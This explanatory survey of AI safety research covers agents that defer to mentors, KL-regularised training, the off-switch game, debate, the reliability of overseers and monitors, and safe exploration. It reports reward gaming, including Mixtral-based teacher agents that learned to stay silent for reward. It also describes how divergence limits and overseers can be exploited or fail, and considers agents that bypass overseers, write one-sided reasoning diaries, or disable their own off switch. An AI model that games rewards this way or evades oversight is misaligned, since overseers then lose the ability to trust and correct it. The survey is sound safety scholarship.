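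Suppose the agent runs a chemical plant with two valves. Under one hypothesis, valve A starts production and valve B destroys the plant. Under the other, the valves are reversed. The mentor is an experienced operator who, under both hypotheses, never opens the destructive valve. At first the agent can't open either valve, because for each valve there is a hypothesis under which the operator would never open it. So the agent defers to the operator, who opens A. The second hypothesis gave that action zero probability, so the agent rules out that hypothesis and can open A itself from then on.

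The proof requires the mentor to be *sane*, in Kosoy's term. A sane mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it has at least some fixed chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. That chance can be small. Suppose the operator usually waits, which is safe but unproductive, and opens the right valve only 1% of the time. The agent learns nothing from watching the operator wait, since both hypotheses predict it, so it will defer to the operator about 100 times on average before it learns which valve is right. After that, it can open the valve every time and do far better than the operator.

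As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its regret per step shrinks towards zero and it defers to the mentor on a shrinking share of steps. But the bounds get worse quickly as the number of hypotheses grows. With 100 hypotheses, and ignoring constants, the bound on regret is uninformative until the agent gives weight to rewards more than a trillion steps away. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so there is a small chance that it drops the true one and could then enter a trap.

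Finding a mentor who avoids every trap may be harder than any of this. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) extends the result to "corrupt" states, in which the mentor's advice and the reward signal stop being reliable. The agent stays out of these states if the mentor would never lead it into one. Kosoy calls the requirements on the mentor "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". They also assume that the mentor can already avoid any catastrophe, which makes the model unsuitable for studying AI that prevents catastrophes, her ultimate interest. *New paper* (2019), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that its mentor couldn't handle alone.

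### Reusing answers from similar states

Kosoy's method also requires a finite number of states, whereas a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice. The agent that Plaut and colleagues designed in 2025 can face infinitely many states and starts with no knowledge of how the world works. It doesn't use its rewards, so it learns only from its mentor's answers. It aims to perform nearly as well as the mentor, who may be far from perfect, while asking less and less often.

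The agent can reuse the mentor's answer only if similar states call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call their version of this assumption *local generalisation*. If the agent copies an action the mentor chose in a state at distance *D* from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most *L* × *D* from what it would be if the mentor chose an action for the current state, where *L* is a fixed number. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it must be able to measure the distance to the nearest relevant state.

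Suppose an agent monitors a vessel whose pressure ranges from 0 to 10 bar, and decides at each step whether to heat the vessel or vent it. The mentor vents whenever the pressure is above 5.6 bar, but the agent doesn't know this rule. A learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, and the agent looks for the nearest past state in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose the predicted action. If that state is within 0.5 bar of the current pressure, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

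| Step | Pressure | Guess | Nearest matching answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 bar | Heat | None | The agent asks, and the mentor heats |
| 2 | 5.3 bar | Heat | 0.3 bar away | The agent heats |
| 3 | 7.0 bar | Heat | 2.0 bar away | The agent asks, and the mentor vents |
| 4 | 6.8 bar | Vent | 0.2 bar away | The agent vents |
| 5 | 5.4 bar | Vent | 1.6 bar away | The agent asks, and the mentor heats |
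| 6 | 5.8 bar | Heat | 0.4 bar away | The agent heats, **but the mentor would have vented** |

At step 5 the agent already has the mentor's answer from 5.0 bar, only 0.4 bar away. It still asks the mentor, because that answer was to heat and the agent's guess is to vent.

The agent makes a mistake at step 6, but local generalisation limits the added risk of catastrophe. If *L* is 0.1% per bar, heating at 5.8 bar adds at most 0.04 percentage points. But if the vessel always bursts when heated above 5.7 bar, *L* is at least 10 per bar, the limit is far above 100%, and the agent's mistake destroys the vessel.

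### How the proof works

The proof uses three *reductions*, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The proof starts from an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action at every step and then receives the right answer. If the mentor's rule comes from a simple enough family, such an algorithm makes few mistakes in total.

In the first reduction, the algorithm queries the mentor at random steps and receives the answer only then. If it queries on one step in 30, it may make up to about 30 times as many mistakes as it would if it received the answer at every step.

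The second reduction adds the distance check from the example. The agent still makes mistakes, but only near an earlier answer, so each adds little risk. Designers set a stricter distance limit for longer tasks, so the total added risk shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer.

The third reduction shows that the same agent also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor. It could lose reward by ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached, or by acting worse than the mentor would in the same state. A low total risk of going astray limits both losses. Suppose a task has 10,000 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of ending up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone. Even if it earns nothing after that, it loses at most 100 steps' worth of reward on average, or 1% of the total.

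The rule "vent above a certain pressure" belongs to a simple family because one number determines it. For this family, the proof also requires some randomness in the states, since an adversary who could choose each pressure exactly could keep making the agent guess wrong.

In their earlier paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues proved that if the mentor's rule can be anything at all, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. For example, imagine that the range of pressures is divided into 100,000 narrow strips and a coin toss decides the mentor's action in each. An agent that acts a million times, spread evenly over the strips, and asks 10,000 questions has no answer for at least 90% of the strips, so it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each mistake adds only a tiny risk,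 because the same action is right in some nearby strip, but so many mistakes can add up to a large risk.

### Why more measurements mean more questions

The number of questions depends heavily on how many measurements describe a state. When the agent at the vessel guesses correctly, it asks only if it has no matching answer within 0.5 bar. A range of 10 bar can hold at most 20 points that are more than 0.5 bar apart, so correct guesses can lead to at most 20 questions about heating and 20 about venting. If the state also includes a temperature on a similar scale, there is room for at least 400 such points, and with ten measurements there is room for more than 10 trillion.

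Plaut and colleagues prove that when *n* measurements describe the state and a task lasts *T* steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). This power is always less than 1, so both grow more slowly than *T*, but the difference is slight when there are many measurements. Ignoring constants, an agent on a million-step task asks on about 3% of steps with one measurement and about 53% with ten. The share falls to 1% after 100 million steps with one measurement and after 10⁴⁴ steps with ten.

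Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for agents that can recover from any error, so the possibility of irreversible errors doesn't seem to be what makes the bound so weak.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, and it has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. The CoinRun agents that Trinh and colleagues tested were far worse at this, and mostly asked for help after they had already passed the coin. Starting the agent with a record of earlier decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks. A mentor may also be unavailable, which is why Liaw and Plaut studied an agent that abstains instead of asking.

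### Staying close to predicted human behaviour

Answering so many questions would take much of a mentor's time. Developers of language models have used a less demanding method, in which they train a model to predict what people write, then train it further to earn rewards while limiting how far it strays from the original predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all the leading language models of the time were trained this way, and argued that the method becomes unreliable with more capable agents.

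Developers usually measure how far the agent departs from the predictions by the *KL divergence*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines it as the sum, over all possible actions *x*, of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)), where *P*(*x*) is the agent's probability of taking action *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the predictor's probability for it. If the agent always takes an action that the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the predictor gives the action zero probability, the divergence is infinite. So if *Q* described real people exactly, any finite limit on the divergence would stop the agent from doing something that people would never do.

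But *Q* is only a prediction of what people do. Suppose people would never press a certain button, but the predictor is uncertain and gives pressing it a 1% chance. The prediction is still good, since the divergence of real people from the predictor is only about 0.01. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it but presses the button one time in a hundred, so the agent's divergence from real people is infinite.

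A reward-seeking agent can exploit this error in novel situations. For every model of how people behave, there is a twin that makes identical predictions until a certain event happens for the first time, then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. Like the ruinous copies in Cohen and Hutter's proof, the twin never loses probability relative to the original before the event. If the twin takes 20 more bits to write down, its probability is about a millionth of the original's. Once the event happens, the agent can act as the twin predicts for the rest of its life, and its total divergence from the predictor is at most about 14. A divergence limit higher than that wouldn't stop it, even if no person in the data would ever behave that way. Realistically, the twin would need more than 20 extra bits, because those bits have to describe the event, the goal and a way of searching for plans.

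More data about people barely helps. As the record grows, the simplest unprecedented event still to come gets more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The teacher who stopped talking

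Cohen and colleagues tested whether an agent could exploit a real predictor, using Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent built on the same model wrote the teacher's. The agent earned more reward the more positive each student reply sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), over which the agent's total divergence from Mixtral's own predictions could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

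The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. Agents with a limit of 20 also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. They used up much of their allowance in the first few replies. After that, silence used little more of it, because Mixtral predicted from the earlier replies that the pattern would continue.

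A divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour that the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the limit-20 agents 89% of the time and over the limit-10 agents 85% of the time.

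The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily push a predictor into simple behaviour that people rarely show. The theorem's more alarming conclusion also requires that plans earning nearly the maximum reward be simple to describe, which the experiment doesn't test. The experiment also involved no unprecedented event, and its result, a silent teacher, is far from a catastrophe.

### Don't do anything I mightn't do

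Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the limit but changing the predictor. The new predictor uses the committee guardrail's rule to choose a set of plausible models of human behaviour, then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose a person can either press the button or wait, and three models put the chance of pressing at 0, 1% and 2%. The predictor assigns 0 to pressing and 98% to waiting. The remaining 2% is the chance that it asks a human.

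If the true model is in the set, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than people have of taking it, so the agent can't press a button that people would never press. Similarly, Kosoy's agent takes an action only if the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis.

The new predictor comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which covers agents that cannot restart after a mistake. They proved that the chance of the agent asking for help shrinks towards zero over time, but nobody has found a practical way to compute the predictor. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss a plausible model. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could prevent some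 superhuman achievements. Curing malaria, for example, might require steps no person would have taken.

### What each result demands of the mentor

All these methods replace some of the agent's danger prior with the mentor's judgement. If the mentor would enter a trap, an agent that only matches the mentor's performance may enter it too. The table also includes the two pessimistic agents that consult mentors.

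| Result | What the mentor must do | What else the result assumes | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, sane mentor | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best long-run action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and finitely many states | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Kosoy, corrupt states | Also never lead the agent to a state where advice or rewards are unreliable | As above | As above, without entering corrupt states |
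| Plaut and colleagues | Follow a fixed rule from a known, simple family, though the rule may be imperfect | Local generalisation and accurate distances between states | Nearly as much reward as the mentor |
| Cohen and colleagues, changed predictor | Never do what the agent must not do | A true model of the mentor among those the predictor considers | Probably never does what the mentor would never do |
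| Cohen and Hutter, pessimistic agent | Act when asked, with any harm the mentor causes falling outside the guarantee | Some prior probability for the real world | Eventually at least the mentor's reward, and probably never the first to cause a given event |
| Ebtekar and Cohen, Golden Handcuffs | Never cause a catastrophe, even after taking over halfway through a task | Some prior probability for the real world | Nearly the best mentor's reward, and never the first to trigger a simple enough event |

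## Deferring to overseers who have no precedent either

The guarantees for mentors mostly assume a mentor who already avoids traps. In an unprecedented situation, the agent often proposes a plan no human would have thought of to an *overseer*, a human or institution that can veto the plan but doesn't choose the action. The overseer has never seen the situation either, so it isn't obvious how reliable their approval is.

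Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals would be disastrous, and an overseer flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, she approves 100 disastrous ones and 89,100 harmless ones, so the chance that an approved proposal is disastrous is 100 in 89,200, or about 0.11%. A second overseer can't tell the two kinds apart and flags 10% of both. He approves 900 disastrous proposals and 89,100 harmless ones, so the chance is still 1%.

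| Disastrous plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged | Risk from an approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 10% | 1.05% |

In the last row, approval makes matters slightly worse, which can happen if the overseer looks for the wrong warning signs. Someone in 1930 who judged refrigerants by whether they were flammable or toxic would have preferred CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, to ammonia.

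It is hard to tell which row an overseer belongs in, because the overseer who flags 90% of disasters rejects 10.8% of all proposals and the one who flags 10% rejects almost as many, 10%. To measure the difference, a tester needs plans already known to be disastrous, and an unprecedented regime has none. Old disasters are a poor substitute, because the overseer has probably read about them. The result also depends on the assumption that 1% of proposals are disastrous, which is itself a danger prior. If 10% were disastrous, even the better overseer would leave a risk of about 1.2% that an approved proposal is disastrous.

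### Avoiding disaster and recognising it

A person's safe record doesn't show that they can judge someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the sequence is too complicated for the mentor ever to stumble into.

Suppose a chemical process has 20 steps with 10 options at each, and exactly one sequence produces a lethal gas. A technician choosing at random would hit on that sequence once in 10²⁰ attempts. But if an agent shows her the sequence and asks for approval, she may see 20 ordinary steps and agree. She could have almost no chance of recognising the danger, even though she would almost certainly have avoided it by herself.

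Kosoy's agent takes only actions that the mentor might take, so it relies on the mentor to avoid disaster. Critics asked her why anyone should expect to find a mentor who avoids every catastrophe and sometimes takes the best action. Judging an AI's actions would require understanding much of its reasoning, including its beliefs about how the world works. If the AI hands over control halfway through building a nuclear reactor, a mentor who knows nothing about reactors may do something disastrous.

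Kosoy agreed that a mentor who acts sensibly alone might not do so when taking over from an AI whose reasoning is hidden. She suggested that the mentor keep a diary of their reasoning, which the agent would treat as part of its environment. A sensible mentor wouldn't build a reactor before reading an explanation of reactors. An agent limited to what the mentor might do would therefore have to write an explanation that the mentor could have written and would find convincing. Another critic imagined an AI building a complicated gadget that turned out to be a self-replicating robot. Kosoy replied that the mentor wouldn't build something complicated without understanding it, so the agent couldn't either.

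She accepted that the diary isn't enough to prevent manipulation. The agent could write down every argument the mentor might have thought of for a plan and leave out every argument against it. An honest diary can also be wrong. Midgley could have written a sincere and convincing explanation of why his refrigerant was safe.

### The off-switch game

An agent that can act without approval needs a reason to wait for it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

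If the human always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she will stop the robot only when stopping is good for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The overseers from the first calculation show how human mistakes affect whether a robot should defer. Let a harmless plan be worth 1, a disastrous one −20, and switching off 0. If 1% of plans are disastrous, acting immediately is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 on average. Waiting for the overseer who flags 90% of disasters is worth about 0.87. Waiting for the one who flags 10% of everything is worth only 0.71, because he blocks harmless and disastrous plans at the same rate. A robot that cares only about human welfare would therefore wait for the first overseer and bypass the second.

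Even the better overseer isn't always worth consulting. If a disaster were less than 11 times as bad as a harmless plan is good, she would lose more value by blocking harmless plans than she would save by preventing disasters.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the value of its action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*

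Here Δ is how much better waiting is than the robot's best alternative. *S* is how much the human's chance of approving rises, on average, for each extra unit of value, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her decisions don't depend on the action's value, *S* is zero and waiting can't be better.

Suppose μ is 1 and σ is 2, and the human approves whenever her estimate of the value is positive. If her estimates are perfect, Δ is about 0.40. If they typically miss by 2 units, Δ falls to about 0.17. If they typically miss by 4, Δ is about −0.06, so the robot does better to act without her.

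The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because he couldn't tell whether the car was driving badly. An adult overseeing an unfamiliar technology could be in a similar position.

Designers can make the robot less sure of itself, which increases σ² and gives it more reason to wait. But a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that some uncertainty is necessary when the human isn't fully rational, and warns that a system whose learning method ignores uncertainty may disable its own off switch.

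A human can also be perfectly rational but lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI that has to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which system its code was written for. Each combination is equally likely:

| | Old code | New code |
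|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **New system** | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the AI always asks without saying which code it has, the human does best to approve only on the new system, which yields an average of 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. So under the best arrangement, the AI sometimes acts without asking the human, even when the human is perfectly rational.

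Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, there is a best arrangement in which the AI never waits. An overseer facing a new technology may well know nothing about the physics that the agent doesn't. She probably still knows more than the agent about what she wants, such as how much risk she would accept for a better refrigerator. That knowledge gives the agent a reason to consult her, but it doesn't help her predict what the refrigerant will do.

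An agent can also have a reason to defer that doesn't depend on what the human knows. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate reward functions intended to guarantee that an agent is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. These functions are strictly ranked and, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes, don't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences. Such an agent could defer even to an overseer who knew nothing useful. That would keep the overseer in control, but if he flagged 10% of safe and dangerous plans alike, the plans he approved would still carry a 1% risk.

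### Judging disasters before they happen

Overseers might do better if they could practise on imaginary cases. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a model of this kind, *learning with catastrophes*. Before the agent acts in the real world, a judge can look at any record of observations and actions, including invented ones, and say whether the agent made a catastrophic decision. Once the agent is acting, it has no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

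With unlimited computing power, a program could search every possible environment for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe, add that case to the training data as a mistake, and repeat. If the agent learned competently, the search would eventually find nothing. But an environment that can produce 10 different observations at each of 20 steps already allows 10²⁰ sequences, too many to search exhaustively. Christiano therefore suggested training a second AI as an adversary that looks for situations in which the first would fail.

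The judge still has to recognise the catastrophes, and Christiano acknowledged that a powerful AI might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human. He wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that was more competent than the agent being trained, but left open how to build such a team. The model also assumes that some way of behaving is safe whatever the environment does. A commenter pointed out that this can't hold if the environment can do anything and the judge considers only the outcome.

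*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) tests a method called ReQueST. A program first learns how the environment responds to actions, for example from random movements. It then invents sequences of behaviour and asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. These include sequences it is unsure about and sequences it expects to be especially good, especially bad or unlike anything the user has labelled so far. The agent starts work only after learning from these labels.

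In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during testing. Agents trained with earlier methods went straight to the goal during training, so they never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time in testing. The ReQueST agent recognised every unsafe state and never entered one.

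However, the users were simulated and already knew which states were unsafe. Leike and Reddy (2019) add in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that the program's model of the environment can be hard to obtain, and that they had shown the method working only in fairly simple simulations.

The method would help most with disasters that people can recognise from a description but might not foresee. A chemist in 1930 would have labelled as unsafe a world with little ozone and high rates of skin cancer, but no program using the chemistry of the time would have shown him such a world.

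### Letting two AI systems argue

Kosoy hoped that *debate* would deal with the arguments missing from the diary. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Each system has a reason to point out what the other omits.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life and supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each judge read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending a true statement and the other a false one.

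Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, and the judge could ask it questions. The share of correct answers in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. This second arrangement is closer than debate to an agent presenting its own plan for approval.

The best result came from letting several people read a debate and combining their votes, giving more weight to the more confident voters. This raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer made almost no difference.

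These gains are small compared with those in the first calculation. If an overseer is right 57.6% of the time about disastrous and harmless plans alike, approval reduces a 1% risk to about 0.74%. At 65.3% accuracy, it reduces the risk to about 0.53%.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

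*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged it. The judge's score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The critic improved that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model combinations and made no significant difference in the other two.

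The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge also checked its claims instead of just summarising them. For example, a critic can claim that a particular input makes a program fail, and the judge can work out whether it does. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

In both experiments the researchers knew the right answers. Other people understood the technologies even if the judges didn't, and a computer could check the programs. If nobody knows how a new material behaves, a critic can still find gaps in the case for using it, but the judge may have no way to tell which gaps matter.

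A related idea is *decomposition*, in which the overseer checks many small questions instead of one large plan. It has a similar limit, because the answers are useful only if someone thought to ask the right questions. Small errors also add up. An overseer with a 99% chance of answering each of 30 independent questions correctly has only a 74% chance of getting them all right.

### How well do experts foresee new events?

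An overseer could instead consult people who forecast for a living or know the field well. In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 169 domain experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Outcomes are now known for 38 of its 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had put the probability of this at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests, though all four errors partly reflect a single underestimate of how fast AI would improve.

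But experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. An overseer therefore can't correct such forecasts simply by assuming that everything will happen sooner than experts expect.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would be useless for setting a danger prior, since it would never predict an unprecedented disaster.

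Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But people who were more accurate in the short run didn't have consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risks, so an overseer can't use their record to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides more direct evidence about how well experts judge untried proposals. In the study, 43 researchers each carried out a research idea from either a human expert or an AI system, spending about 100 hours on average. Other experts had rated the ideas beforehand, and a similar group of reviewers rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

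The AI's ideas averaged 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness, which fell to 4.1 after someone tried them. The human ideas scored 4.8 both times. On most measures, ratings before and after the work were only weakly correlated.

The ideas were all about language technology, came partly from an older model, and involved no danger, so the exact numbers don't apply to disasters. But the experts overrated the AI's ideas much more than the humans' ideas. An overseer used to judging human proposals could make the same mistake with an agent's safety claims.

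### What an uninformed overseer still adds

An overseer can catch some of an agent's mistakes without being better than the agent, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose an AI monitor flags 90% of disastrous plans and 10% of harmless ones, leaving a 0.11% chance that an unflagged plan is disastrous. A second monitor that makes exactly the same errors wouldn't change that risk. But a human who flags only 50% of disastrous plans and 10% of harmless ones would reduce it to about 0.06%, provided her errors are independent of the monitor's.

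AI systems often make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) estimates that, on questions that call for a rough number, 30 answers from different small models are worth only about 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, 30 answers with an error correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 4.4.

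Better models may make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

Human errors aren't fully independent of AI errors, though. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' biases across subject areas already resembled those of the models. He compared only five areas, but the result makes sense because models learn from what people write. If a danger is missing from everything people have written, human and AI overseers are likely to both miss it.

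Requiring approval also creates a delay, during which evidence can arrive from elsewhere. Frances Kelsey's requests for more evidence kept thalidomide off the US market until warnings came from Germany and Australia. Delay helps only if someone is learning about the danger in the meantime, which is one reason to expand an agent's permissions slowly instead of just postponing a decision.

An overseer can also make someone accountable for the decision. An official who has to sign a document and give written reasons is more likely to ask awkward questions, and other people can check those reasons. Kent could criticise the Brookhaven review because the physicists had published it. But accountability has little value if a disaster leaves nobody to hold anyone responsible.

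Finally, approval can express consent. People can reasonably accept a risk that nobody knows how to estimate, as patients do when they volunteer for the first trial of a drug. But an overseer can consent only on behalf of people who have given them that authority, and a gas that spreads around the planet affects many who haven't. Consent also depends on an honest description of the risk. If the overseer can't distinguish disastrous plans from harmless ones, the people affected should hear that the risk is still 1%, not just that an expert has approved the plan.

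## Widening the set of permitted actions step by step

An overseer who can't judge a bold plan may still be able to judge a small change to something that already works. If the agent makes that change and nothing goes wrong, the result is evidence about whether the next small change is safe. The agent starts with a *safe set*, the actions that someone has judged safe enough to take, and adds only actions whose safety follows from the results of similar ones.

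That inference needs an assumption about how quickly safety can change. Suppose an agent controls a pump's speed and can measure a safety margin, which must not fall below zero. At the present speed, the margin is 1. If the agent assumes the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of speed, it can raise the speed by 0.5, because the margin would then fall by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the margin actually falls by 20 per unit, the same step takes it to 1 − 10 = −9, and the pump fails.

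As in Liaw and Plaut's model, the limit on slope is the danger prior. The agent remeasures the margin after every step, but those measurements can't confirm the limit. In the table below, the agent assumes a limit of 2 in two possible worlds. In the first, the margin falls by 0.4 per unit of speed throughout. In the second, it falls by 0.4 per unit until the speed is 1 unit above the start, then by 20 per unit.

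| Speed above the start | Margin if the slope stays gentle | Margin if the slope steepens at 1 | Largest next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.22 | 0.51 | **−3.8** | 0.26, if the pump survived |

In the gentle world, the steps shrink along with the margin, so the agent gets ever closer to the dangerous speed of 2.5 without reaching it. In the other world, the agent takes two steps, finds a slope five times gentler than it had allowed for, and destroys the pump on the third step.

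### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. The designer supplies at least one safe action to start from, a safety threshold *h* and a slope limit *L*. SafeOpt admits a new action *x′* if some action *x* in the safe set satisfies

ℓ(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *h*

where *d* is the distance between the two actions and ℓ(*x*) is the lowest value of safety at *x* that is still plausible after noisy measurements. If the pump's margin of 1 could be wrong by 0.2, for example, ℓ is 0.8 and the next step can be only 0.4. Measuring again at the same speed reduces the error and so allows a longer step.

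To choose its next action, SafeOpt considers the safe actions that might turn out best and those near the edge of the safe set that might allow the set to grow. It then picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain. A simpler algorithm that always chose the most promising safe action sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre actions at the edge that would have expanded the set to include better ones.

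Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, SafeOpt never takes an action whose value is below the threshold and eventually finds nearly the best action it can safely reach. It may never find the best action overall. For example, if every pump speed between 3 and 4 is dangerous, no chain of safe steps leads from a speed below 3 to an excellent setting at 5.

One test of SafeOpt used film ratings and counted a recommendation as unsafe if the user had rated the film below average. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had given a top rating, SafeOpt made only safe choices in its first four recommendations. An ordinary algorithm with no safety rule recommended *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had disliked, on its fourth try. Another test used recordings of how rats with spinal injuries responded to electrical stimulation, which can be painful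 if the electrodes are badly placed. SafeOpt explored much of the safe region, while the ordinary algorithm soon chose an unsafe setting. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to real four-rotor drones, starting from controller settings already known to be safe.

These tests show that the method works when the assumption about slope is roughly right. For the rats, Sui and colleagues could use data from 351 stimulations to estimate how quickly responses change from one electrode placement to another, but an agent in unprecedented conditions has no such data.

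They also say that in practice the algorithm can work without *L*. It then relies on its statistical model, a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a value and an uncertainty for each untried action from the results of similar ones. But the Gaussian process has its own setting for how similar the results of nearby actions are likely to be, so the designer still has to make much the same assumption.

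### A way back

Unlike the pump, which can go straight from one speed to another, a vehicle has to pass through the places in between, and it may reach a spot that is safe in itself but has no safe way out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to such cases. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a new state only if the state is above the safety threshold, the agent can reach it from the safe set, and a safe route leads back.

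The researchers tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover, using real height data for a 120 by 70 metre area. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set its limit at 25 as a precaution. It started on fairly flat ground near a hill too steep to climb and a crater it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. When the researchers stopped requiring a way back, the rover soon got stuck. When they removed the slope limit instead, it drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.

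The return requirement protects directly against traps, but only if the agent knows where its actions lead. The rover knew that driving north would take it to the next square north, even though it didn't know the heights in advance. An agent releasing a new organism doesn't know where the organism will go or how to get it back.

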